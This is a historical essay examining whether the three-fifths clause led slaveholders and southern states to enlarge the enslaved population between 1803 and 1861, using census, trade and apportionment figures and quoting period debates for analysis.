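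The evidence for this motive is also indirect and rests largely on the order of events. The motion to reopen the trade passed less than two weeks after the legislature passed a resolution celebrating the purchase. Concannon Smith finds Shugerman convincing but says that no direct evidence connects the purchase to the repeal. The purchase also gave Charleston's merchants a new market, so they would have wanted the ports open then for commercial reasons. Cabot attributes the vote to pressure from merchants and from planters who needed labour for cotton.

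Morgan (2025), in *Final Controversies over the US Slave Trade, 1803–1807*, also emphasises commerce. He argues that the purchase raised the prospect of greater demand for slave labour, which Charleston could supply by sending Africans on to New Orleans and Natchez. He stresses that politicians in the state and in Congress disagreed about whether this was desirable, and kept arguing about it after the ports opened. Attributing a single plan to South Carolina would therefore be a mistake. Shugerman may be right about some of the politicians who voted for the repeal, while others simply wanted cheaper labour.

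South Carolina's congressmen all opposed the repeal, as one of them, Huger, told the House in February 1804, although they defended the state's right to import slaves. In March the Weekly Raleigh Register reported that no speaker in the House had defended the state's action. The House was considering a tax of ten dollars on each imported slave, the constitutional maximum, and voted 56 to 50 to postpone the bill. Members of Congress had more reason than anyone to care about the size of their delegation. But they had little to lose by opposing the repeal, because the legislature had already acted and they wanted to avoid the tax.

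### The Southern votes for the federal ban

In December 1806 President Jefferson asked Congress to prohibit the trade from the first day the Constitution allowed. The House passed the ban in February 1807 by 113 votes to 5. Du Bois does not break down the vote by state, but many southern members must have voted for the ban. Ohio and the states from Pennsylvania northward had only 77 of the 142 seats in the House, so at least 41 of the 118 members who voted came from the slave states to their south, and at most five of them voted against it.

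These members were closing off a source of representation for their section. If the trade had continued at its 1807 rate of about 33,000 people a year, it would have brought in 330,000 over ten years. Counted at three-fifths, they would have added about five seats at the ratio of 40,000 persons per seat set after the 1820 census. The 1807 rate was unusually high because importers were hurrying to beat the deadline, so five is closer to a maximum than a forecast, but it is more than the four seats Georgia held in 1807.

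The vote is weaker evidence about motives than these numbers suggest. Only South Carolina was importing legally, so members from the other southern states were not giving up growth in their own states' counts, and they may have preferred that South Carolina not gain on them. Many also expected smuggling to continue. Southern members said openly that nobody could enforce a strict law in the South, and a member who believed that would not have thought he was giving up much.

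Fear of revolt was one reason southerners supported a ban on the slave trade. Du Bois considers the Haitian revolution one of the main reasons the ban passed at the earliest possible date. Southern politicians had been warning about revolt for years, including when Congress debated slavery in Louisiana in 1804. Fisher's *Slavery and the Slave Trade in the Louisiana Purchase, 1803–1812* quotes Senator John Breckinridge of Kentucky, who feared that slaves in the South would "produce another St. Domingo". In December 1804 North Carolina's legislature proposed a constitutional amendment to let Congress ban the trade without waiting for 1808, and Maryland supported it. Both states had many slaves and gained representation from them.

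Virginia also had a financial reason to oppose slave imports, because a ban would raise the value of its surplus slaves, as Charles Cotesworth Pinckney pointed out at the Convention of 1787. In a January 1788 speech to South Carolina's legislature, reprinted by ConSource, he called Virginia's opposition "interested and inconsistent". He was a rival who wanted to keep the trade open, so his word alone proves little. But the behaviour of some southern members of Congress in 1807 supports his claim. The Senate's bill would have forbidden traders to ship slaves by sea from one state to another, and John Randolph of Virginia fought that provision harder than any other. He said that southerners would defy it and he would "begin the example". Congress compromised by forbidding the coastal trade only in vessels under forty tons. Randolph still objected, because he thought any such limit threatened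 owners' rights over their slaves.

Southern members also fought over what should happen to Africans whom smugglers brought in after 1807, a question that takes up forty of the sixty pages of reported House debate. Many northern members wanted to free these people, perhaps after a term of indentured labour. Southerners wanted the government to seize and sell them. Peter Early of Georgia said that freeing them would turn loose "firebrands" among the white population, and that nobody would inform on smugglers if the Africans were then freed. The House split 60 to 60 on an amendment to prevent anyone from being sold as a slave under the act. Members from the six southern states all voted against it, and Speaker Nathaniel Macon of North Carolina broke the tie in their favour. The final act left the decision to the states. Alabama and Mississippi, then a single territory, later provided for public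 auctions, and North Carolina ordered such people sold for the benefit of the state.

A southern member who wanted to increase his state's representation should have supported freeing the imported Africans, as long as they stayed in the state. The Constitution counted free people and indentured workers in full, so 35,000 freed Africans would have added a whole seat, while the same number of slaves would have added three-fifths of one. Southern members unanimously chose the option that gave their states less representation because they wanted to keep free Black people out and to avoid a law that cast doubt on property in slaves.

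Morgan notes that Congress passed the ban without much pressure from abolitionists, and that few members dwelt on the cruelty of the trade. The law removed foreign competition for Virginia's slaveholders and left the sale of slaves between states almost untouched. After 1808, cotton planters who wanted more slaves and would not buy from smugglers had to buy them from other Americans.

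## Births, sales and westward movement of enslaved people, 1808 to 1860

The enslaved population of the United States more than tripled between 1810 and 1860, although importing slaves was illegal throughout that period. Smugglers landed some Africans, but births account for nearly all of the growth. *The Antebellum Slave Trade*, an economic history, finds that natural growth outweighed imports in every decade but one between 1790 and 1860.

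The population figures below come from *Total Slave Population by State, 1790-1860*. They exclude the territories, so part of the increase between 1810 and 1820 comes from the admission of new states. *Speculators and Slaves in the Old South* (Tadman, 1977) estimated natural growth (births minus deaths) and the net number of people whom traders and migrating owners took out of the exporting states.

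| Decade | Slaves in the states at the start | Natural growth over the decade | Net number taken from exporting states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1810–1820 | 1,130,781 | 30.5% | 123,000 |
| 1820–1830 | 1,529,012 | 31.2% | 155,000 |
| 1830–1840 | 1,987,428 | 23.8% | 285,000 |
| 1840–1850 | 2,482,798 | 27.8% | 184,000 |
| 1850–1860 | 3,200,600 | 23.4% | 251,000 |
| 1860 | 3,950,546 | | |

The three-fifths clause is not needed to explain this growth. Births had exceeded deaths among slaves in Virginia and Maryland since about 1710, almost eighty years before the Constitution counted slaves toward a state's representation. Growth also slowed while the clause was in force. *Negro population* (2009) puts the increase of the Black population at 38 per cent in 1800–1810, when South Carolina was importing Africans, and 22 per cent in 1850–1860. The number of slaves needed for one House seat nearly quadrupled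 over the same period, but it is hard to believe that this led owners to reduce births on their plantations.

Louisiana's sugar parishes show that the three-fifths credit had little influence on owners' choices. An enslaved person there added as much to the state's count as one on a cotton plantation, yet in the 1850s deaths exceeded births by about 13 per cent of the enslaved population. Sugar planters worked people exceptionally hard. They also bought roughly two men for every woman because they wanted strength at harvest, whereas planters trying to increase the count would have bought more women.

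### Virginia's sales and its seats

Tadman estimates that rather more than a million enslaved people moved between the slave states from 1820 to 1860, and that traders carried at least 60 to 70 per cent of them. The rest went west with their owners. Pargas, in *Slavery and Forced Migration in the Antebellum South*, gives a figure of at least 875,000 people removed from the Upper South in the same period. Tadman also estimates that an enslaved child under ten in the Upper South in 1820 who lived to 1860 had about a 29 per cent chance of being sold to a trader and taken to an importing state.

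Owners were sending away people who counted toward their own states' House seats. Virginia lost the most people this way. Its seat counts below come from the Senate's apportionment table.

| Census | Virginia's seats | Seats in the House | Net slaves taken out of Virginia in the previous decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1810 | 23 | 181 | 41,000 |
| 1820 | 22 | 213 | 76,000 |
| 1830 | 21 | 240 | 76,000 |
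| 1840 | 15 | 223 | 118,000 |
| 1850 | 13 | 234 | 89,000 |
| 1860 | 11 | 241 | 83,000 |

From 1810 to 1860, about 442,000 more enslaved people left Virginia than arrived. Maryland lost more than 140,000, and its delegation in the U.S. House fell from nine members to five.

Free people were leaving Virginia too, but the effect of slaves leaving can be roughly separated from theirs. Virginia, including what is now West Virginia, had about 394,000 slaves in 1810, according to Teaching American History's *Number of Slaves in the Territory Enumerated 1790 to 1850*. If none had left and their number had grown at Tadman's rates of natural increase, Virginia would have had about 1.32 million slaves in 1860 instead of 491,000. Three-fifths of the difference is 496,000, or four House seats at 122,614 persons per seat.

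The state's free population was 582,000 in 1810. If it had grown 4.5-fold by 1860, as the country's did, it would have reached about 2.65 million instead of 1.1 million. That difference corresponds to between twelve and thirteen seats.

The loss of enslaved people explains about a quarter of Virginia's decline, and slow growth of the free population explains the rest. The free population grew slowly because Virginians left and because immigrants settled elsewhere. The two causes overlap, since a planter who moved to Alabama with his slaves reduced both populations. *Economics of American Negro Slavery* shows that the enslaved population shrank relative to the white population, from about 78 slaves for every 100 white Virginians in 1820 to 47 in 1860.

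Four seats were a real loss, but the owners who caused it were paid for the people they sold. The clearest case is the 1830s, when 118,000 enslaved people left Virginia, enough to have been worth almost exactly one seat after the 1840 census. If traders took 60 per cent of them at $600 each, Virginian sellers received about $43 million, nearly three times the price of the Louisiana Purchase. The $600 price comes from an abolitionist article of the time, The Liberator Files' *Slave Trade in the United States*, which gives $900 as more likely. The article estimates exports for the whole South in that decade at 233,543, fewer than Tadman's 285,000, so the abolitionists were not exaggerating the scale of the trade.

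The seller also gave up the slave's labour, so he gained only the difference between the western price and what the slave was worth to him in Virginia. Even a gain of a few dollars would have outweighed his share of one House seat, which he divided with every other voter.

A state legislature could act for all its voters, and in 1789 and again in 1791 Quakers asked Maryland's to restrict the sale of slaves out of the state. Tadman reports that it refused because a ban would interfere with property, keep slaves from a warmer climate and hinder a reduction in the Black population that legislators wanted. Maryland had ratified the Constitution in 1788, so the legislators knew that each slave counted toward the state's seats in the House, but they still preferred to have fewer.

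Some importing states also limited the arrival of enslaved people. Mississippi's constitution of 1832 barred traders from bringing in slaves for sale starting in May 1833, and Louisiana restricted the trade after Nat Turner's 1831 revolt in Virginia. Traders evaded these laws, and Mississippi still gained about 102,000 slaves in the 1830s. But the restrictions suggest that lawmakers in these states did not put gaining seats in Congress first.

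This evidence counts against the idea that owners or states held on to slaves to keep seats. It is less informative about the South as a whole. A slave whom a trader took from Virginia to Mississippi still counted as three-fifths of a person in a slave state, so the South's total did not change. Southerners who cared about the combined strength of the slave states had no reason to object to the trade.

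### Whether owners deliberately encouraged births

Historians disagree about whether owners interfered to increase the enslaved population's high natural growth, partly because they define slave breeding differently. Sutch (1986), in *Slave Breeding*, defines it as owners' interference in the sexual lives of slaves that was meant to increase births and did. Pritchett (2017), reviewing the book *The American Slave Coast*, says most scholars use the term for methods borrowed from animal husbandry. He objects that the book's definition, which covers everyone who profited when a child was born into slavery, would make almost every slaveholder a breeder.

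Ulrich Phillips, a Georgia-born historian who defended slavery, wrote in 1918 that there was "no shred" of evidence that owners bred enslaved people, but later historians found some. Frederic Bancroft showed from southern newspapers that owners valued fertile women highly, offered rewards for births and sometimes punished women who had too few children. Former slaves described arranged marriages and forced matings, and some described men whom owners hired out to father children. Pritchett points out, however, that travellers wrote about breeding but none saw it. No reference to a breeding farm has turned up in thousands of letters between interstate traders, who wrote frankly about what they were buying and selling.

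Owners profited from births. *The Economics of African American Slavery* (Sutch 2018) reviews the calculations of the economists Alfred Conrad and John Meyer, who in 1958 estimated the annual return at 4.5 to 6.5 per cent on a male slave in a typical case and 7 to 8 per cent on a female slave. A woman's price reflected the children she might have as well as the cotton she would pick.

In *Time on the Cross* (1974), a much-disputed book on the economics of slavery, Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman rejected the view that owners bred slaves. They argued that slaves ate well and that owners encouraged stable families. Engerman suggested that leaving couples alone may have been the best way to increase births. But a good diet is a weak explanation for the growth of the enslaved population, because about 46 per cent of enslaved children died before fifteen, against 28 per cent of white southern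 children. The population grew because women started having children young and had many of them, at short intervals.

From a sample of farms in the 1860 census, Sutch calculated that enslaved women had 323 surviving children per thousand woman-years of prime fertility in the slave-exporting states and 260 in the importing ones. The highest rate on record, from the Cocos-Keeling Islands in the Indian Ocean, was 371. Sutch acknowledges that high rates alone do not prove interference by slaveholders, because good health and early marriage could have had the same effect.

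Sutch's more original argument is about the ratio of women to men. An owner who needed a fixed number of field hands would get more children from a workforce with more women. On the exporting states' farms that had any women, Sutch found 1.3 women for each man, and a third of the larger farms had more than 1.5. The ratio of children to adults was more than a third higher where there were two or three women for each man than where the numbers were equal.

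Sales alone could have produced the same surplus of women, because teenage boys were 50 per cent more likely than girls to be sold in the 1850s. Many single men also belonged to owners with only one slave, and some women had husbands on neighbouring farms. Women on farms with balanced numbers of men and women had more children each. Sutch's data therefore fit both a deliberate policy on some farms and ordinary selling. In 1986 he concluded that only a minority of owners practised breeding, but that it had probably still raised the growth rate. Pritchett's view that nobody knows how many owners did it seems safer.

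As Sutch and Pritchett describe the fertility dispute, however, both sides treat the motive as entirely financial. Sutch's 1986 review explains the practice by the income from sales, the growth in an owner's wealth, and the need of planters on poor land to stay in business. Representation is not part of his explanation. That is what one would expect, because the median age at sale in the exporting states was sixteen, so a child born for the market appeared in only one or two censuses in its home state before adding to another state's count.

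### The Missouri debates

The count entered the argument over whether slavery should spread. In February 1819 James Tallmadge, a New York congressman, moved to bar more slaves from entering Missouri, which was applying for statehood, and to free the children of slaves there at the age of twenty-five. The House passed both parts, by 87 votes to 76 and 82 to 78, but the Senate rejected them.

Southern members of Congress argued that moving a slave from Virginia to Missouri created no new slave, and that spreading the same number of people over more land would improve their treatment and make emancipation easier. This argument became known as diffusion. Jefferson gave the best-known version in a letter of April 1820, writing that the movement of slaves between states "would not make a slave of a single human being" who was not one already.

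Opponents, among them the Baltimore lawyer Daniel Raymond, answered that people multiply faster where they have room. The dispute was over whether births and deaths depend on land and demand. Jefferson's arithmetic holds only if they do not, because otherwise opening a territory enlarges the enslaved population even if no one arrives from abroad.

Later figures do not settle the matter, because nobody can observe how fast the population would have grown if Congress had confined slavery to the old states. Growth did not speed up after Missouri became a state in 1821. Tadman's rate is 31 per cent for the 1820s and between 23 and 28 per cent in each later decade. Fertility was also higher in the states people left than in those they entered, the reverse of what we would expect if more room alone raised births. But new land raised the price of slaves everywhere, and higher prices gave owners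 in Virginia and Maryland more reason to welcome births. The reply to Jefferson may therefore have been right about the effect but wrong about where it would happen.

Rufus King of New York, who had objected to importing and counting slaves as a Massachusetts delegate in 1787, calculated that five free people in Virginia had as much say in electing the House as seven in a state without slaves. He accepted that the original states had agreed to this arrangement, but denied that Congress had to extend it to new states beyond the Mississippi.

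The three-fifths clause did not change Missouri's number of House seats. The 1820 census counted about 66,600 people there, 10,222 of them slaves. Missouri's population amounted to 1.56 seats with three-fifths of the slaves included and 1.41 without them, so the state would have received one seat either way.

In the Senate, unlike the House, the Constitution gives every state two seats whatever its population. Missouri had as many senators as New York, which had twenty times as many people. In 1820 Congress admitted Maine as a free state and authorised Missouri to form a constitution without a ban on slavery. When Missouri joined the Union in 1821, there were twelve free states and twelve slave states. The 1820 act also barred slavery from the rest of the Louisiana Purchase north of 36°30′.

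For southern politicians interested in power, a new slave state was worth far more than a larger enslaved population. Such a state needed enough settlers for statehood and a constitution that allowed slavery, and ten thousand enslaved people were as useful for this as a hundred thousand. This motive could explain a wish to spread slavery thinly over many states, but not a wish to increase the number of enslaved people.

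### What emancipation did to the count

Abolitionists often called the three-fifths clause a bounty on slavery, but Frederick Douglass, who had escaped slavery in Maryland, disagreed. In a speech in Glasgow in 1860, he argued that "instead of encouraging slavery, the Constitution encourages freedom", because a Black person in a free state counted for two-fifths more than one in a slave state.

His arithmetic was correct. A state that freed *n* slaves gained 0.4 × *n* in its count if they stayed and lost 0.6 × *n* if they left. The figures below show the 241 House seats after the 1860 census divided in strict proportion to population under three rules.

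| Rule for the fifteen slave states | Approximate seats |
|---|---|
| Slaves left out | 74 |
| Slaves counted at three-fifths | 87 |
| All slaves freed and still living there | 95 |

The three-fifths clause gave the slave states about thirteen more House seats than they would have had if slaves had not been counted, and emancipation would have given them eight more. After the Civil War, Republicans in Congress faced the prospect of the defeated states returning with more seats than before. The second section of the Fourteenth Amendment provided for reducing a state's representation if it kept adult men from voting.

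Before the Civil War, white southerners showed little interest in the extra House seats their states could have gained by freeing enslaved people. In 1806 Virginia began requiring newly freed people to leave the state within a year or risk being enslaved again. A freed person who stayed would have added two-fifths of a person to the state's count for apportionment, while one who left reduced it by three-fifths. Maryland began paying in 1832 to send free Black people to Liberia, and each departure reduced its count by one.

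This weakens the abolitionist claim but does not refute it. Most white Virginians who discussed emancipation wanted freed people sent away, and the three-fifths clause did reward keeping slaves over removing them. Virginia would have lost 2.4 of its 11 congressional seats if it had sent all 491,000 of its slaves abroad in 1860. Virginia's House of Delegates considered gradual emancipation combined with removal in January 1832, a few months after Turner's revolt, and voted 73 to 58 against moving toward abolition. Yet its members allowed owners to sell people out of the state, which reduced the count in the same way and by much more than any removal scheme that was attempted. If the loss of representation had stopped them from freeing slaves, they should have objected to these sales as well. Thomas Dew, the Virginia professor who wrote the best-known defence of the vote, based his argument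 on property rights and the cost of deportation.

The three-fifths clause may also have prolonged slavery by giving its defenders more votes in Congress and in presidential elections. *A Compact for the Good of America?*, published by AAIHS, a society of intellectual historians, calculates that each southern vote carried slightly more weight than a northern one in the First Congress and nearly twice as much by the Thirty-sixth (1859 to 1861). The clause caused only part of this gap. In 1860 it raised the slave states' count by 29 per cent over their free population, and most of the rest of the gap came from the two electors that every state receives for its senators, which favour small states. The extra votes helped slaveholders to resist emancipation, but they did not depend on any owner or state trying to enlarge the enslaved population.

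### State legislatures that counted slaves and those that did not

Slave states also had to decide whether to count slaves when they divided seats in their own legislatures. Each slave counted there added more representation than in Congress. Under Georgia's constitution of 1798, which used the three-fifths rule, a county moved from two members to three when its weighted population reached 7,000, and to four at 12,000. The 5,000 weighted persons needed to go from three members to four equaled about 8,300 slaves, while a seat in Congress at the time required 55,000. The gain was also shared among far fewer voters.

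If the credit had influenced where enslaved people were taken, they should have been taken toward states that counted them. The next table compares each state's rule for its lower house with Tadman's estimates of the net movement of enslaved people.

| State | Slaves in the count for the lower house | Net movement of slaves, 1820–1860 |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | Three-fifths | +41,000 |
| Florida | Three-fifths | +26,000 |
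| North Carolina | Three-fifths from 1835 | −117,000 |
| Alabama | None | +178,000 |
| Mississippi | None | +223,000 |
| Arkansas | None | +81,000 |
| Texas | None | +128,000 |

The great majority of enslaved people taken west went to states that did not count them when apportioning legislative seats. A planter who moved from Georgia to Alabama gave up the weight that his slaves had carried in the state legislature, and tens of thousands of planters made similar moves. The comparison is rough because the states that did not count enslaved people also had cheap, new cotton land, and many of their settlers were small farmers who opposed counting them. It shows that land and cotton prices outweighed any effect of counting, but it cannot show that counting had no effect.

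Credit for slaves in apportioning seats mattered in disputes among white people over power. Most of Virginia's slaves lived in the east, and at the constitutional convention of 1829–30 western delegates asked for seats in proportion to white inhabitants. Eastern delegates wanted to count slaves or the taxes paid on them, arguing that a western majority would otherwise tax their property heavily. The east kept control of the legislature, and western resentment contributed to West Virginia's separation in 1863.

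A second Virginia convention, in 1850–51, apportioned the lower house by white population, as the west wanted, and left the east a majority in the Senate. As part of the bargain, eastern slaveholders also received favorable tax terms. The new constitution exempted slaves under twelve from taxation and taxed older ones as if none was worth more than $300, when a young field hand sold for two or three times as much.

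## The campaign of the 1850s to reopen the African slave trade

By the late 1850s an able-bodied adult slave cost about $1,000, and some politicians in the cotton states wanted to buy slaves from Africa again. Leonidas Spratt, who edited the *Standard* in Charleston, South Carolina, had been calling for this since 1853. He promised southerners that importing Africans would win them more power in Congress, a motive that opponents of the trade had warned of in 1787.

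### Spratt's reasons

In his 1858 pamphlet *Foreign Slave Trade the Source of Political Power*, Spratt argued that no constitution could protect the South unless the South matched the North in people and states. He put the population at 16 million in the North and 10 million in the South, and the North's lead at two votes in the Senate and more than fifty in the House. The North also gained 350,000 immigrants a year. Few immigrants went south, because they did not want to compete with slaves. Federal law stopped the South from importing Africans.

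Spratt made the same case on 13 December 1858 as a member of South Carolina's House of Representatives. In *Speech upon the Foreign Slave Trade*, he told the members that five million foreigners had gone to the North since 1808 while no slaves had come to the South. All the Africans who came, he said, would bring "a direct increase of representation in the national legislature". In his earlier pamphlet he had written that every 50,000 slaves would give the South "30,000 votes" in Congress, by which he can only have meant 30,000 persons in the count.

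His other reasons would have been just as good if the Constitution had not counted slaves at all:

- Cheap slaves would turn settlers in the western territories into slaveholders, who would vote to make new slave states.
- Four million slaves supported six million white people, so more slaves would support more white people. Each slave "might be said to bring his master with him".
- More labour would raise the value of southern land, mines and railways.
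- Three million white southerners had no connection with slavery and competed with slaves for work. If they could buy slaves at import prices, they would defend the institution.
- The federal law that treated slave trading as piracy implied that slaves were stolen goods, and repeal would remove the insult.

Spratt put political power first in his title and his opening article, but he gave the three-fifths count only a sentence or two there. Most of the rest is about white settlers and new states. He never mentioned the 1860 census, which would have had to count the new arrivals before they could add a seat. He warned that the North was preparing to seize the presidency in 1860, but that election would use seats apportioned under the 1850 census, so Africans landed after 1858 could not have affected it.

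The resolutions Spratt defended in December asserted that the southern states were supreme on questions of slavery and asked South Carolina's members of Congress to work for repeal of the federal restrictions. Passing them would not have brought in any enslaved Africans. Spratt said the resolutions mattered even if no southern state ever wanted another African.

### The price of a seat

Under the 1850 apportionment, Spratt's 50,000 slaves counted for less than a third of a House seat. A full seat took about 155,000 slaves, and about 204,000 after the next census. Prices varied with the source of the slaves. Spratt thought Africans could sell profitably at $150 each if the trade were legal. In April 1859 a group of Mississippi buyers advertised for a thousand, aged fourteen to twenty, at $300 each.

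| Price per person | Cost of one seat, 1850 ratio | Cost of one seat, 1860 ratio |
|---|---|---|
| $150 (Spratt's price for legal imports) | $23 million | $31 million |
| $300 (the Mississippi offer) | $47 million | $61 million |
| $1,000 (an able-bodied slave in the South) | $155 million | $204 million |

Nobody would have paid even the lowest of these sums for a seat. But if the law allowed imports, planters would buy Africans for their labour, and a legislator could consider the seats an added benefit when he voted.

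The bonus was small beside the gap Spratt wanted to close. *Freedom and Slavery, and the Coveted Territories*, a map of the 1850s, gave the free states 144 House members and the slave states 90. Closing that 54-seat gap would have required about 5 million more persons in the South's count, or 8.4 million enslaved Africans, more than twice the number of slaves already in the country. Matching the 350,000 immigrants who went north each year would have taken 583,000 Africans a year. Spratt cited an estimate of 150,000 a year for the trade in 1840.

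His idea that each slave would bring a master improves these figures. If one and a half white people came with every slave, each African would add 2.1 persons to the count instead of 0.6, and 167,000 Africans a year would match the North's immigration. But he also planned to unite white southerners by having the three million with no stake in slavery buy the imported slaves, and those people were already in the count. Only Africans whose buyers came from outside the South would bring the extra representation.

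Spratt also blamed the 1808 ban for the South's loss of equality. If traders had kept landing Africans at the exceptional 1807 rate of 33,000 a year until 1850, and this added population had grown by 28 per cent a decade, the slave states would have had about 2.4 million more slaves, enough for sixteen more House seats. Even on these assumptions, which favour Spratt, the ban explains less than a third of the gap in seats between the slave states and the free states.

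### Ten thousand Africans for Kansas

Settlers from the North and South had been fighting since the mid-1850s over whether Kansas would allow slavery. Spratt said that ten thousand slaves would have secured the territory where ten thousand masters had failed. He claimed that every settler who opposed slavery there would have bought a slave at $150 and become a defender of slavery.

Ten thousand slaves would have added 6,000 persons to the count, about a fifteenth of a House seat, and would have cost $1.5 million at $150 each. If Spratt was right that they could win a new state for the South, doing so would have been far cheaper than adding a House seat in an existing state. In that case, the Africans would have added to southern power by changing how white settlers voted.

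Missouri had about ten thousand slaves when it became a slave state, so the number was not absurd. Spratt was also right that slaveholding was barely established in Kansas. According to *History of the United States*, most of the proslavery leaders there were adventurers without property or slaves. But he put the population at 100,000, which implies perhaps 25,000 grown men, so ten thousand slaves would have been enough for at most two in five of them to own one. He offered no evidence that opponents of slavery would have wanted slaves. Northerners were also still arriving, and some moderate southerners were ready to accept a free state. Kansas joined the Union as a free state in January 1861.

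Politicians more influential than Spratt agreed with him about new states. Alexander Stephens of Georgia, later vice-president of the Confederacy, told his constituents that "slave states cannot be made without Africans". Senator Jefferson Davis of Mississippi, later its president, did not want Africans in his own state because he feared too many would come. He made an exception for Texas, New Mexico and any land the United States might acquire south of the Rio Grande. If Davis had mainly wanted House seats, keeping Africans out of Mississippi would have made little sense, since each one would have counted toward its representation.

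### Governor Adams and the South Carolina legislature

Governor James Adams of South Carolina had already asked the legislature to support the trade in his annual message of 1856. Adger's *A Review of Reports to the Legislature of S.C.* summarised the message in a Presbyterian journal in 1858. Adams argued that the world wanted more cotton than the South could grow without more labour, and that high prices would encourage rivals in India and Algeria. He also objected to calling the trade piracy. Near the end he added that the South needed more slaves to regain equal power in the federal government.

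A committee of the legislature reported in his favour. It estimated that 130,000 slaves had left the state since 1820 and that 5 million acres of good land lay uncultivated. The committee wanted cotton to fall from fifteen cents a pound to ten, so that foreign manufacturers would keep depending on slavery. Adger observed that the committee gave "a mere glance" to northern immigration and the contest for the territories.

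J. Johnston Pettigrew, the committee's only dissenter, answered arguments about cotton, the loss of slaves to the West and poor white southerners. In Adger's account, Pettigrew thought these were the only arguments for the trade he had to answer. If House seats had been important to the committee's case, he would probably have attacked the argument about them too, since it was easy to refute with arithmetic.

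Adams may also have proposed reopening the trade to hasten secession. He belonged to a faction that had wanted South Carolina to secede after Congress passed the Compromise of 1850, a set of laws on slavery and the territories. StudySC's *James Hopkins Adams* describes him as looking for an issue that would unite southerners and hasten their break with the North, but reports that most southerners found the proposal too radical. Adams ran for the U.S. Senate in 1858 and lost to James Chesnut, a more moderate candidate, according to the South Carolina Encyclopedia.

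### The Southern Commercial Conventions

Spratt and his allies had more success at the Southern Commercial Conventions, annual meetings of delegates who discussed trade and railways and, increasingly, politics.

| Convention | What the delegates did about the slave trade |
|---|---|
| New Orleans, 1855 | Sent a resolution for repeal of the federal ban to a committee, which never reported it |
| Savannah, 1856 | Voted 67 to 18 against debating repeal, but appointed a committee to collect facts |
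| Knoxville, 1857 | Refused to call reopening inexpedient, and opposed the treaty that kept American warships off Africa to catch slavers |
| Montgomery, 1858 | Tabled Spratt's resolutions for reopening, and declared that no state should attempt it while in the Union |
| Vicksburg, 1859 | Voted 40 to 19 that all state and federal laws against the trade should be repealed |

The conventions had no power to change laws, and the Vicksburg vote overstates southern support for repeal. About a dozen opponents walked out after threats of violence, and Virginia, Maryland, Kentucky and North Carolina cast no votes. Alabama, Arkansas, Georgia, Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas voted for repeal, Tennessee and Florida voted against it, and South Carolina split evenly.

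The six states that voted for repeal had all gained slaves from the domestic trade. Virginia, Maryland and North Carolina had lost them, and slaveholders there would have received lower prices if Africans had come on the market. Florida was an exception, a buying state that did not vote for repeal. If the delegates had been concerned with the South's strength in Congress, Virginians would have had as much reason as Mississippians to want more people in the southern count. The division between buyers and sellers suggests that most delegates were thinking about the price of slaves.

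Southerners in Congress were more willing to defend slavery's reputation than to reopen the trade. In December 1856, 57 southern members of the House refused to call reopening "shocking to the moral sentiment" of enlightened people, but only eight refused to call it unwise or inexpedient.

### Southern opponents

Pettigrew accepted slavery and defended it in racist terms, but he thought imports would damage it. More Africans would lower the price of slaves already in South Carolina. He believed the new arrivals would also be less productive than American-born slaves and harder to control, so planters would have to rule by force and might stop living on their land. Poor white men would gain nothing, because imports would cheapen their labour, their only asset. He calculated that halving the price of slave-grown crops would take more than ten million Africans.

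Pettigrew's argument about births bears on Spratt's promise of power. He thought that owners who could cheaply replace enslaved people took less care to keep them alive. Traders had brought about 400,000 Africans to the United States, and their descendants numbered about 4 million. Saint-Domingue had received 800,000 between 1680 and 1776 and had only 290,800 left. Climate, sugar and the ratio of men to women also help explain the difference, so the comparison does not prove him right. But if he was even partly right, imports would have replaced some births, and the South's count would have grown by less than the number of people landed.

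Adger's objections were mainly moral. He saw no wrong in holding the slaves already in the South, but he condemned the wars that African chiefs fought to obtain captives and the separation of families. He also feared that the debate would divide southerners who needed to stand together.

Pettigrew claimed that the proposal could not win a tenth of South Carolina's votes. He may have been too confident, since he soon lost his own seat. In Georgia, a motion to remove the ban on the trade from the state constitution failed by one vote. Louisiana's lower house approved a plan to import 2,500 Africans as "apprentices" bound for at least fifteen years, but it fell two votes short in the state Senate.

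Because apprentices counted in full, 2,500 of them would have added 2,500 to Louisiana's count, while the same number of slaves would have added 1,500. A minority report at Vicksburg also favoured apprentices, on the ground that the system was legal and the federal ban was unlikely to be repealed. The gain in the count would have been small, and neither scheme's backers are known to have mentioned it.

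### Smuggling

Some southerners imported Africans illegally rather than wait for the ban's repeal. In late 1858 the yacht *Wanderer* landed about 400 Africans in Georgia, and a federal prosecution failed to punish its captain. Senator Stephen Douglas of Illinois believed that smugglers had brought in more than 15,000 people in 1859, and one man involved in the trade boasted of sixty or seventy cargoes in eighteen months. These claims are doubtful because few landings are confirmed and both sides had reason to exaggerate, since southern radicals wanted the ban to look unenforceable and northern newspaper editors wanted to alarm their readers.

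Even Douglas's figure would have added only 9,000 people to the 1860 apportionment count, less than a tenth of a House seat. Smugglers were responding to the price of slaves, which was several times what it cost to land an African.

### Secession and the Confederate ban

Historians disagree about whether the campaigners mainly wanted to import enslaved Africans or to provoke a quarrel with the North. Ronald Takaki, in *A Pro-Slavery Crusade* (1971), emphasises troubles within the South, including white southerners' doubts about the morality of slavery and the resentment of those who could not afford slaves. Manisha Sinha's *The Counterrevolution of Slavery* (2000) places the campaign within South Carolina's long movement for a separate nation. Walter Johnson, in *River of Dark Dreams* (2013), connects it with the fear in the Mississippi Valley that high prices would shut white men out of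 slaveholding. In these accounts, gaining House seats is at most a supporting reason for the campaign.

Spratt's words support both readings. In the pamphlet he said the South had to fight its battle inside the Union, and in the speech he said the slave trade might save the Union. But he also wrote that if the Union had to break over the trade, "then let it break". When he asked the legislators whether demanding repeal would force a confrontation, he answered that a confrontation was perhaps "the most devoutly to be wished for". The editor of a modern reprint of the speech credits him with turning the commercial conventions into a vehicle for secession. Demanding repeal suited that purpose because Congress was almost certain to refuse, whatever he expected importing Africans to achieve.

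The seceding states could have reopened the African slave trade in 1861, but their constitution banned the importation of Africans from any foreign country except the slaveholding states and territories of the United States. It also kept the three-fifths count, so each enslaved African brought into a state would still have added to the population used to apportion its seats in the Confederate Congress.

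The ban does not prove that seats had never mattered. Once the southern states had seceded, a larger southern count no longer protected slavery from a northern majority, although a state that imported Africans could still have gained seats at the expense of other slave states. The Confederates also had strong reasons to ban the trade. They wanted Britain and France to recognise their government, and they needed Virginia and the other slave-selling states to join them. To press those states to join, they gave their Congress the power to ban the import of slaves from any state outside the Confederacy.

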